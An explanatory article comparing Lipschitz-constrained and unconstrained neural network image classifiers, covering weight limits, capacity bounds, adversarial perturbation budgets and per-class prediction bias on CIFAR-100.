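# Lipschitz-constrained and unconstrained neural networks compared on class bias, adversarial attack and pruning

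## What does it mean to constrain a network's weights?

A neural network classifier is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a sequence of layers and produces one score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights little by little until most of the network's predictions on a set of labelled examples are correct. Ordinary training does not limit how large the weights grow or how far they move from their random starting values.

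A constrained model is a network whose weights are kept within set limits during training. In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Graf, Zeng and colleagues limited how strongly each layer of an image classifier can amplify a difference between two inputs and how far the layer's weights can move from their starting values. They found that both limits could be quite tight before test accuracy suffered. So two networks can be equally accurate on new images even though one had much less freedom in training. They may still differ in which classes they favour, how easily an attacker can fool them and how many weights they can lose before they fail, none of which test accuracy measures.

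### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it choose another class. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on Lipschitz-constrained networks, note that Battista Biggio (a co-author of the tutorial) and others had independently fooled support vector machines and neural networks in a similar way.

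Unlike ordinary noise, these changes are found by deliberate search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes them as small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced small networks to zero accuracy with changes of typically 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but about half of them were still labelled correctly.

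An attack needs a size limit, or it could replace the whole picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how we measure size. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single value. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives the usual reason for using $\ell_\infty$ with images, which is that a small change to every pixel can be invisible.

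The two budgets allow different attacks. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 0.01 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ size of $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$. Changing only one number by 0.55 gives the same $\ell_2$ size but an $\ell_\infty$ size 55 times as large.

### The Lipschitz constant of a layer and of a network

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

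$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2 \le L\,\|u-v\|_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } v.$$

Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, the constant is easy to find. The added vector cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, so only the matrix matters. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

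Two inputs that differ by $(1,-1)$ are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Their outputs differ by $(3,-1)$, which has length $\sqrt{10}$, so the layer stretches the distance by a factor of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Two inputs that differ by $(1,1)$ produce outputs that differ by $(3,9)$, a factor of $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$, which is the largest for any direction. If the difference between the inputs goes once around a circle of radius 1, the difference between the outputs traces an ellipse whose half-axes have these two lengths. They are the singular values of $A$, and the larger one is the layer's Lipschitz constant. It is larger than every entry of the matrix, so inspecting the size of individual weights is not enough to find it.

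A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image and applies the same few weights at every position. This is a linear map whose very large matrix contains one copy of the filter per position, so its constant is again the largest singular value. Fixed nonlinear functions sit between the linear layers. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which never moves two points further apart, so its constant is 1. However, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review of the field, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that standard attention layers, the core of today's language models, have no finite constant over all inputs and would have to be redesigned to be limited in this way.

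Layer-wise bounds combine by simple rules. Suppose two inputs lie a distance $d$ apart. A layer with limit $s_1$ leaves them at most $s_1 d$ apart, the next at most $s_2 s_1 d$, and so on, so along a chain the limits multiply. Many image networks, however, consist of residual blocks. In these a shortcut carries the input around a few layers (the branch) and adds it to their output. When two functions add, their stretching can add too, and the limit for the whole block is

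$$s_{\text{block}} = \operatorname{Lip}(\text{shortcut}) + s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k .$$

Multiplying these block limits together gives the product bound for the network.

Shortcuts can greatly increase a network's Lipschitz bound. Sixteen layers in a plain chain, each with a limit of 0.8, have a product bound of $0.8^{16} \approx 0.03$. If the same layers form eight residual blocks of two, with shortcuts that pass the input on unchanged, each block has a limit of $1 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$, and the network's bound is $1.64^8 \approx 52$. Although every layer shrinks distances, the bound only guarantees that the network stretches them by no more than a factor of about 52.

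The product bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the worst direction of each layer feeds into the worst direction of the next. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, the bound is $2 \times 2 = 4$. But the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With many layers the gap can become huge. Szegedy and colleagues listed upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and these multiply to roughly 790,000 even without the network's normalization layers. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, which makes it impractical for large networks.

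### Distance from the starting weights

The other limit, a distance constraint, caps how far each layer's trained weights may end up from a set of reference weights. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) allowed any fixed reference, such as zero or, for a residual network, the map that leaves its input unchanged. Graf and colleagues, who extended their proof, used the initial weights.

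They measured the distance with a $(2,1)$ group norm. The weights of a convolutional layer form a block of numbers $K_{ijkl}$ with four indices: output channel $i$, input channel $j$, and the position $k,l$ within the filter. (A channel is one layer of an image, such as its red component, or one of the many feature maps inside the network.) The norm collects the weights that share an output channel and a filter position, takes the Euclidean length of each such group, and adds up the lengths:

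$$\|K\|_{2,1} = \sum_{i,k,l} \sqrt{\sum_j K_{ijkl}^2}.$$

The distance constraint is then $\|K - K^0\|_{2,1} \le b$, where $K^0$ holds the initial weights and $b$ is the limit. Here is a tiny layer with two input channels, two output channels and a filter two pixels wide, after some training:

| Output channel | Filter position | Change in the two weights | Length of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
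| 1 | left | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | right | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | right | 0, 0.2 | 0.2 |

The distance is $0.5 + 0 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.7$. The Euclidean length of all eight changes is about 1.14. The group norm is larger when the same Euclidean length of change is spread across more groups. For example, moving one group by 1 gives a distance of 1, while moving four groups by 0.5 each gives a distance of 2.

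The norm is applied to the filter weights rather than the large matrix because the matrix repeats the filter at every position, and a norm on the matrix would count every copy. For a 3 by 3 filter on a 32 by 32 image, an inequality derived by Graf and colleagues implies that the matrix norm is at least 341 times as large as the filter norm, although the layer has no more freedom.

A layer can meet a limit on its Lipschitz constant without meeting a limit on how far its weights move from their initial values, and vice versa. For example, a layer that starts as the identity matrix and ends as its negative has a Lipschitz constant of 1 before and after training, but all of its non-zero weights have changed sign. A layer that starts with a constant of 10 and doesn't change during training can still amplify a change in its input tenfold.

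### Why the limits reduce what a network can fit

Graf and colleagues chose this pair of limits because both appear in a bound on the network's empirical Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Take $n$ data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, give each a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin, and pick the function in the set $\mathcal{H}$ that agrees best with those labels. The average agreement over all coin tosses is the complexity:

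$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \sigma_2 h(x_2) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

Two data points, each labelled $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin flip, are enough to show how Rademacher complexity behaves. If the set contains a single function with outputs of $\pm 1$, its agreements and disagreements with the labels cancel on average, so the complexity is 0. If the set contains two functions, one always answering $+1$ and the other always $-1$, one of them fits the labels perfectly when both coins land the same way, and both score 0 otherwise, so the complexity is one half. If the set contains a function for each of the four possible labellings, the complexity is 1, the maximum for functions of this kind.

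Low complexity limits overfitting. With high probability, test error exceeds training error by no more than about twice the complexity plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. This bound is uninformative for ordinary networks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about the level of guessing. A set of functions that can fit any labelling has a complexity near 1, so the bound allows any test error.

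To get a smaller number one has to shrink the set, and this is where the two limits come in. The proof asks how many representative networks it takes so that every permitted network lies close to one of them. Fewer representatives mean lower complexity. Consider one layer $i$ in a chain. The larger its distance limit $b_i$, the more room its weights have and the more representatives it needs. How finely these must be spaced depends on the other layers. Earlier layers can enlarge the signal that reaches layer $i$, and later layers can enlarge any small error made there. Up to constants and the size of the data, the contribution of layer $i$ is therefore

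$$C_i \propto b_i \prod_{l \ne i} s_l ,$$

where $s_l$ is the Lipschitz limit of layer $l$. The bound combines these contributions over all layers. Doubling every distance limit roughly doubles it. Doubling every Lipschitz limit in a chain of eleven layers multiplies it by about $2^{10}$, or a thousand.

The bounds offer a way to compare networks and a reason to control these particular quantities, but the resulting numbers should not be treated as guarantees. Graf and colleagues evaluated a dozen such bounds, including their own, on two networks trained on CIFAR10, and every one exceeded 1, where a bound rules nothing out.

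Nobody can compute the exact complexity of a large network either. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, estimate it by attaching a small extra output layer that tries to predict random labels from the network's internal features. For one large image model trained on the correct labels, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Training the features to prevent this reduced the capacity to memorize but did not reliably improve predictions. Test accuracy rose by 1.5% on the ImageNet photo collection and fell on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR10.

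### Three things that go by the name of capacity

"Capacity" loosely means how rich a set of functions a network can represent, but papers use the word for at least three quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

The oldest measure of a network's capacity is its parameter count, the number of weights. It gives some indication of what a network could fit in principle. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with only $2n+d$ weights that can fit any labelling of $n$ points of dimension $d$. But the count doesn't reflect what training does with the weights, so it is the same whether a network learns real labels or memorizes random ones.

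Weight norms measure how far the weights are from zero. Examples include the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of all the weights together. *The $\varphi$ Curve* (2025) compares four norm-based measures of capacity on two-layer networks of varying width and finds that the most suitable is the path norm, which is computed from the weights along each path from input to output.

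Distance from initialization is the norm of the change in the weights during training, rather than of the weights themselves. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, argue that this is the better measure for networks that start from random values. Widening a network raises its Frobenius norm even before training, because a wider network's random starting point lies further from zero. In their experiments on CIFAR10 and handwritten digits, the distance from initialization mostly stayed constant or fell as the networks grew wider. It rose when they corrupted more of the labels, so it tracked how much the network had to memorize.

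Pruning can reduce a network's capacity in one sense while increasing it in another. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ has a largest singular value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Setting the $-1$ to zero reduces the number of non-zero weights and the Frobenius norm, but raises the largest singular value to 1.62. If the deleted weight was initialized near $-1$, pruning also increases the distance from initialization. From here on, "capacity" refers to weight norms, including the norm of the change since initialization, except where parameter count is specified.

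### Why a small constant is only half of the argument

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant can be expected to help against attacks, because an adversarial example needs a small change in the input to change the logits enough to alter their order. If the constant is small, the logits can change only slowly as the input moves, so the attacker has to move it further. The distance also depends on the logit gap, the difference between the highest logit and the runner-up. Dividing the weights of the final linear layer, and any constants it adds, by 100 reduces both the Lipschitz constant and every logit gap by a factor of 100, but leaves every prediction unchanged, including those on adversarial examples. *LiST* uses this equivalence explicitly, since dividing the logits by a "temperature" is the same as rescaling the constant. Brau and colleagues point out that a standard network may have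 a much larger gap at a given image than a constrained one and still lose it within a far smaller distance. The gap therefore has to be judged relative to the constant, and the same ratio gives the distance within which a prediction can be proved not to change.

Layer-wise limits act on both parts of that ratio. They restrict how quickly the logits change with the input, but also how far apart training can push them, so the net effect on robustness is hard to predict. The choice of budget adds to the uncertainty, because the limits are Euclidean and an $\ell_\infty$ attack on a small colour image can have a Euclidean length 55 times its nominal size. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) also gives some reason for caution. In its experiments with a different kind of classifier, which assigns an image to the nearest of several learned prototypes, the design of the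 final classification step mattered more for robustness than the training term that controls the Lipschitz constant.

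## How tightly can weights be constrained before test accuracy falls?

To see how weight limits affect a network's behaviour, we need constrained and unconstrained models that are equally accurate on new images, because any difference between them might otherwise only mean that one is the better classifier. Graf and colleagues produced such pairs while measuring excess capacity, their term for the capacity a network has beyond what it needs to reach its test accuracy. For each dataset, they trained the same architecture under many combinations of limits, looked for the tightest ones that did not raise test error, and compared the remaining capacity with that of a network trained without limits. They also asked whether harder tasks need looser limits.

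### Training inside two limits

The experimenter chooses a Lipschitz limit $s$ and a distance limit $b$ before training. The program then gives each layer random weights and rescales them so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly $s$. These rescaled weights become the reference $K^0$. They have a Lipschitz constant of $s$ and are at zero distance from the reference, so at least one set of weights always meets both limits.

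The program then trains the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. SGD takes a batch of images, calculates how the loss (a measure of prediction error) would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These updates don't account for the limits, so after every 15th update the program corrects each layer. It first shifts the weights to the nearest point within distance $b$ of $K^0$, then to the nearest point with a Lipschitz constant of at most $s$.

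The second move can push the weights back outside the distance limit. Repeating the two moves solves this because both permitted regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. When convex regions overlap, moving repeatedly to the nearest point in one and then the other converges to a point in both. Graf and colleagues found that one round every 15 updates was enough to keep the weights close to the overlap during training. After the last update, they ran 15 more rounds so that the final weights would meet both limits.

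CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass in batches of 256 takes 196 updates. The models trained for 200 passes, or about 39,000 updates and 2,600 corrections. Constrained and unconstrained models shared the same learning rate and schedule, which Graf and colleagues chose so that training would converge even under the tightest limits. But only the constrained models started from rescaled weights, so the two kinds of model also differ in their starting scale.

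The limits can also differ between layers of one network. The code that Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) released as *excess capacity* accepts separate limits for the first convolution, the layers inside residual blocks, the shortcuts and the final classifier. Its example run on CIFAR10 limits the Lipschitz constant to 2.0 for the first convolution and 0.8 for the layers inside the blocks.

### Orthogonal and radial projection

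Orthogonal projection moves the weights to the nearest permitted point. Radial projection takes less computation and moves them straight towards the centre of the permitted region until they reach its edge. The centre is zero for the Lipschitz limit and $K^0$ for the distance limit. The table shows both methods applied to a layer with three singular values and to the small layer from the previous section, whose four groups of weights had moved by 0.5, 0, 1.0 and 0.2.

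| Quantity and limit | Before | After radial projection | After orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values, largest at most 0.8 | 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Group distances, sum at most 1.1 | 0.5, 0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.32, 0, 0.65, 0.13 | 0.3, 0, 0.8, 0 |

For the Lipschitz limit, radial projection halves every singular value because one of them is twice the limit. Orthogonal projection lowers only that value, so the layer's effect in the other directions is unchanged. For the distance limit, radial projection shrinks all the changes in proportion, while orthogonal projection subtracts the same length (here 0.2) from each group's change, stopping at zero. The group that had moved least returns to its initial weights, and the group that had moved most keeps more of its change than under radial projection.

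Orthogonal projection takes a lot of computation because it needs all the singular values. A convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 image corresponds to a 65,536 by 65,536 matrix. Graf and colleagues used a shortcut found by Hanie Sedghi and others. If the filter moves one pixel at a time and the image wraps around at its edges, the same singular values can be calculated from 1,024 matrices, each 64 by 64. Lowering some of them generally produces a filter as large as the whole image, so a further step sets everything outside the original small window to zero. Even with the shortcut, orthogonal projection was the slowest part of training. Radial projection needs only the largest singular value, which is quick enough to estimate after every update.

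Graf and colleagues compared three procedures on CIFAR10: orthogonal projection every 15 updates, radial projection after every update, and a single orthogonal projection of a finished, unconstrained network. Orthogonal projection every 15 updates allowed the tightest limits without a loss of test accuracy. They attribute this to the procedure diverting the weights least from the path they would otherwise take during training.

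Projecting the weights only at the end of training failed. By then they are far from the permitted region, and projection moves them to the nearest permitted weights, regardless of how well those classify. When the weights are projected during training, each correction is small and the next updates can make up for it. The result depends on the procedure, and Graf and colleagues suggest that better ways of enforcing the limits might reveal even more excess capacity.

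### The altered network and its accuracy

The main experiments use ResNet18, a common residual network with 18 layers, and make several changes to it. The most harmful change is removing batch normalization, which makes deep networks much easier to train by rescaling each feature inside the network to mean zero and variance one across a batch of images.

Normalization is hard to combine with a Lipschitz limit. After training, a normalization layer divides each feature by a fixed number, its typical spread. If the spread is small, the division strongly amplifies differences, and a tight limit would prevent the layer from normalizing properly. Treating the layer as a fixed operation that always produces unit variance doesn't solve the problem, because that operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Graf and colleagues therefore left out normalization, along with the constants (biases) that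 layers usually add to their outputs.

They also fixed the final layer in advance. Its weight vectors, one per class, point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and its higher-dimensional equivalent for more. For $\kappa$ classes the layer's Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{\kappa/(\kappa-1)}$, or about 1.005 for 100 classes. Because this layer is fixed, both kinds of model can widen their logit gaps only through the earlier layers.

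To meet the conditions for the fast projection, every filter moves one pixel at a time, and the network shrinks its feature maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Where a block doubles the number of channels and halves the resolution, its shortcut is a fixed map with a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{2}$, made from two pooled copies of the input, one shifted by a pixel. If each of the block's two layers is limited to 0.8, the block has a bound of $\sqrt{2}+0.64 \approx 2.05$, compared with 1.64 when the shortcut passes its input on unchanged.

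Removing normalization noticeably reduced accuracy, but the fixed classifier and the new shortcuts did not. The models also trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. The unconstrained network reached 46% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, while *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reports 73.1% for a ResNet18 with batch normalization.

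Measurements of excess capacity in networks without normalization may not apply to networks that have it. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) treats normalization as itself a form of capacity control, and gives about $10^{50}$ as an example of how large the product of the layers' norm bounds can become in a ResNet18.

### The operating points

For each dataset, the operating point is the tightest pair of limits at which test error is no higher than the unconstrained model's. Graf and colleagues looked for it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They repeated the experiment on the two CIFAR datasets with an 11-layer network without shortcut connections. In each cell below, the first number is for the unconstrained model and the second is for the constrained one. The layer constants and distances are medians over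 the layers.

| Network and dataset | Layer constant | Distance from start | Training error | Test error | Norm-based capacity bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 1.63 → 0.80 | 60.3 → 50 | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.21 | $1.0\cdot10^{10}$ → $1.8\cdot10^{8}$ |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 2.17 → 0.80 | 129.1 → 70 | 0.00 → 0.36 | 0.54 → 0.52 | $1.7\cdot10^{11}$ → $2.6\cdot10^{8}$ |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3.05 → 0.80 | 287.3 → 130 | 0.00 → 0.41 | 0.62 → 0.62 | $4.5\cdot10^{13}$ → $8.9\cdot10^{8}$ |
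| Plain network, CIFAR10 | 4.66 → 1.80 | 370 → 200 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.17 → 0.17 | $1.2\cdot10^{12}$ → $6.6\cdot10^{8}$ |
| Plain network, CIFAR-100 | 11.53 → 1.80 | 854 → 200 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.47 → 0.47 | $1.0\cdot10^{16}$ → $6.6\cdot10^{8}$ |

On CIFAR-100, the limits cut the ResNet18's median layer constant by nearly two thirds and the median distance by almost half, without raising test error. The norm-based bound fell about 650-fold on CIFAR-100 and about 50,000-fold on Tiny ImageNet.

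Harder tasks did not need much more capacity than easier ones, but the unconstrained networks used far more on them. Among the unconstrained ResNet18 models, the bound for Tiny ImageNet is 4,500 times that for CIFAR10, while among the constrained models it is only five times as large. However, tightening the constraint beyond the operating point raised test error faster on the harder datasets.

The two CIFAR-100 models have almost the same test error but very different training errors. The unconstrained ResNet18 classifies every training image correctly and gets 54% of the test images wrong. The constrained one gets 36% of the training images and 52% of the test images wrong. The generalization gap, which is test error minus training error, is 0.54 for the unconstrained model and 0.16 for the constrained one. Other kinds of strong regularization can also stop a network from fitting its training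 set, but Graf and colleagues note that this usually lowers test accuracy a lot.

The capacity bound also accounts for the size of the logits by dividing each layer's contribution by a margin $\gamma$, the lead that the correct class needs over the runner-up for a prediction to count as fully correct. Smaller leads count as partial errors. Because the constrained ResNet18 models no longer fit all their training data, Graf and colleagues could not use the smallest lead on the training set as the margin. They instead chose margins that gave both models the same average error on this scale. On CIFAR-100, these margins were 23.4 for the unconstrained model and 1.0 for the constrained one.

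The constrained model's logit gaps are therefore much smaller. Its capacity term is roughly 15,000 times smaller before division by the margin, and dividing by the smaller margin offsets a factor of 23. The bound on amplification thus fell by far more than the gaps did, and this comparison is the one that matters for robustness.

The plain network also tolerated a large reduction, but only down to a layer constant of 1.80. One likely reason is that it has no shortcuts to offset the shrinking that tight limits cause. The limits were also hard to enforce, because projecting the weights after every tenth update kept them within the limits only near the end of training, when the updates had become small.

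There are reasons not to read too much into the exact operating points. Graf and colleagues selected them using the test images, which they defend as legitimate for exploring what is feasible. Picking the best of many runs on the same images can make the constrained models look better than they are, and they ran each combination of limits only once, not with several random starts. An improvement from 0.54 to 0.52 is therefore better read as "no worse". For the later comparisons of class bias, attacks and pruning, they trained 25 constrained and 25 unconstrained ResNet18 models on CIFAR-100, with limits of 0.8 and 70.

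The unconstrained ResNet18 is also a weak baseline. The plain network has fewer layers, yet its test error was lower on both CIFAR datasets (0.47 against 0.54 on CIFAR-100). The plain network's learning rate started ten times higher, so the shared settings may have limited the residual network's accuracy. A stronger baseline would be harder for the constrained models to match, and the tightest limits that match it could be looser.

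### Why the parameter-counting bound hardly moves

Graf and colleagues derived a second capacity bound that relies mainly on the number of weights. On CIFAR-100 it fell only from 930 to 790 for the same pair of ResNet18 models. Leaving out some rounding, it has the form

$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\sum_i 2W_i\Big(\log\big(1+\bar L^2\tilde C_i^2\big)+\psi_i\Big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $W_i$ the number of weights in layer $i$, $\bar L$ the number of layers, and $\psi_i$ a correction smaller than 2.7. The term $\tilde C_i$ is the layer's contribution from the previous section, relative to the margin.

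The norm-based bound is roughly proportional to these contributions, so dividing them all by 650 divides the bound by about 650. In the bound used here, they appear only inside a logarithm, so the same division subtracts $2\log 650 \approx 13$ from a bracket that is roughly 50 for the unconstrained model. The number of weights multiplying the bracket stays the same, and the square root weakens the effect further. The bound should therefore fall to about $\sqrt{37/50} \approx 0.86$ of its unconstrained value, which is close to the actual change.

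The amount of excess capacity depends heavily on the measure, at 650-fold by one bound and 1.2-fold by the other. Theory alone does not settle which bound is better. The parameter-counting bound is much tighter, but both are far too large to be informative. Graf and colleagues prefer the norm-based bound because it better matches the generalization gaps they observed. The match is good for the ResNet18, where the constrained models have similar bounds and similar gaps, between 0.15 and 0.21.

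The norm-based bound tracks the generalization gap less well in the plain network. On CIFAR10 the bound fell about 1,800-fold while the gap stayed at 0.17. The two constrained plain networks have identical bounds, but their gaps are 0.17 and 0.43. Slightly tighter limits reduced the gap noticeably and lowered test accuracy a little. Excess capacity is thus good evidence that weight norms can shrink a great deal without hurting accuracy, but weaker evidence about how well a particular network will generalize.

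### Other measures and other architectures

Later theory has changed both how capacity is measured and the starting point it is measured from. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) builds on the observation that trained weight matrices often have approximately low rank, meaning they act mostly along a few independent directions. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and rank 50, the paper's bound counts about $(512+512)\times 50 = 51{,}200$ weights instead of all 262,144.

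This bound usually works better with zero as the reference than with the initial weights, because a random initial matrix has full rank and subtracting it hides the low-rank structure. By this measure, limiting the distance from the initial weights would not be the natural way to reduce capacity. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds, too, are uninformative for large networks.

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the starting weights as the reference but measures distance from them in the Frobenius norm. It argues that this is more natural because weights tend to stay close to their starting values in that norm during gradient-based training.

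Some evidence suggests that networks with batch normalization can also maintain accuracy with smaller norms. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, a penalty on the layers' largest singular values raised a ResNet18's accuracy from 73.1% to 73.6%. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, the penalty raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%. But a penalty only discourages large values, so these runs do not show how tight a strict limit could be before accuracy falls.

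*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later counterpart to the Lipschitz half of the experiment. Its researchers trained 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR10 and 800 small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on Shakespeare's text. They controlled the weights in different ways but set no distance limit.

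In a comparison of seven methods on CIFAR10, only three came within one percentage point of the baseline's accuracy. Two cap the singular values that are too large, much like orthogonal projection, and the third rescales all singular values, like radial projection. Rescaling did better here than the ResNet18 results suggest, possibly because the optimizer, Muon, makes updates with a small and known largest singular value, so each correction can be small. Standard methods reached the same performance with a lower Lipschitz bound when they used Muon instead of AdamW, a more common optimizer.

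A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 did better on Shakespeare's text than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. They also trained a larger model, with 145 million parameters, on internet text. With a bound of 10, it predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a limit of 16 on each weight matrix, and the Lipschitz bound rose to $10^{264}$.

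Even such loose limits had an effect. The constrained transformers had no normalization layers, and the same design failed to train without weight limits. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with the bound of $10^{264}$ and 148,480 in the baseline. The constrained network operated very far from the worst case that its product bound allows.

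## Do constrained networks favour some classes?

Test accuracy is an average over all classes, so two equally accurate networks can distribute their mistakes very differently. Graf and colleagues looked for such differences by counting how often each of their 25 constrained and 25 unconstrained ResNet18 models predicted each class on the CIFAR-100 test set, which contains 100 images from each of 100 classes. A model without per-class bias would predict every class about 100 times.

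The unconstrained models predicted most classes about 100 times on average, and their counts varied little from model to model. The constrained models' counts varied much more. The most extreme case was class 21, chimpanzee, which 24 of the 25 constrained models predicted at least 100 times. The unconstrained models also favoured this class, so the constraints may have strengthened an existing bias rather than created a new one.

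The constrained models did not make more mistakes than the unconstrained ones. Test errors were about 52% and 54%, so both kinds of model mislabel more than 5,000 of the 10,000 test images. They differ in how their wrong labels are spread across the classes. A model that calls 50 cats dogs and 50 dogs cats is poor at both classes but biased towards neither, because the two sets of errors cancel out. If it calls 50 cats dogs and labels every dog correctly, it is biased towards dogs.

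This kind of bias concerns how often a model gives each answer, not how it treats different groups of people. Research on fairness between people often uses a Lipschitz constraint to express individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions (*Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, 2026). A network that answers "chimpanzee" to every image satisfies any such constraint, yet has the largest possible per-class bias.

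### Why the number of biased classes is misleading

One of the results seems to point the other way. Graf and colleagues found 32 favoured or disfavoured classes for the unconstrained models and only 5 for the constrained ones. They included a class if the range from one standard deviation below its mean count to one above did not contain 100. (The standard deviation measures how much the counts vary between models.) This rule picks out classes on which the models agree, even if the bias is tiny. Here is a made-up example with five models of each kind and a single class:

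| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the class | 103, 104, 105, 104, 104 | 70, 140, 95, 150, 85 |
| Mean | 104 | 108 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 31.4 |
| Range | 103.4 to 104.6 | 76.6 to 139.4 |
| Counts as biased? | Yes | No |
| Average distance from 100 | 4 | 28 |

The constrained models in the example are typically seven times as far from 100, but only the unconstrained ones count as biased under the rule. The real figures fit this pattern. The unconstrained models share many small biases, while the constrained models have larger ones that often change between training runs. People use a network from a single run, so the typical distance from 100 matters more than the number of classes that meet the rule.

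The rule may also miss biases that the constrained models share. Suppose a class has a mean count of 115 and a standard deviation of 30. The range contains 100, so the rule doesn't count the class as biased. But the mean is taken over 25 models, so its standard error is only about 6, and a mean of 115 would be good evidence of a shared bias.

### Possible causes

Graf and colleagues do not explain the bias, and the explanations here are hypotheses. The fixed final layer treats all classes alike, so the preference probably comes from the features that the earlier layers produce.

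The constrained models may be biased because they no longer fit their training data. An unconstrained model that labels every training image correctly predicts each class exactly as often as it occurs in the training set. The constrained model mislabels 18,000 of the 50,000 training images (36%), and nothing in the training procedure makes these mistakes cancel out between classes. The random starting weights and the order of the images could then determine which classes are predicted too often, which would explain why the counts vary so much between runs.

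Other work supports the first step of this argument. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use Rademacher complexity to argue that low capacity raises the minimum loss a network can reach on its training data. Both results concern the total loss, not how it divides among classes.

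The second step is weaker, because a perfect fit balances the predictions on the training images only. The unconstrained models mislabel over half of the test images and still spread their predictions fairly evenly, so something else must keep those mistakes balanced. The 11-layer plain network could test the hypothesis, because its constrained version has a training error of only 3% on CIFAR-100. If poor fit causes the bias, that version should show much less of it.

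Small logit gaps could also cause bias. A Lipschitz limit allows the logits to change only in proportion to the distance between images, so classes with similar images have the least room for a gap between them. A small gap affects training, even though it doesn't alter a prediction by itself. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns the logits into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. If the correct class's logit is 23 higher than those of 99 other classes, all equal, its probability is almost 1 and the image has practically no influence on the weights. If the gap is 1, the probability is below 3% and the image influences the weights almost as strongly as a mislabelled one.

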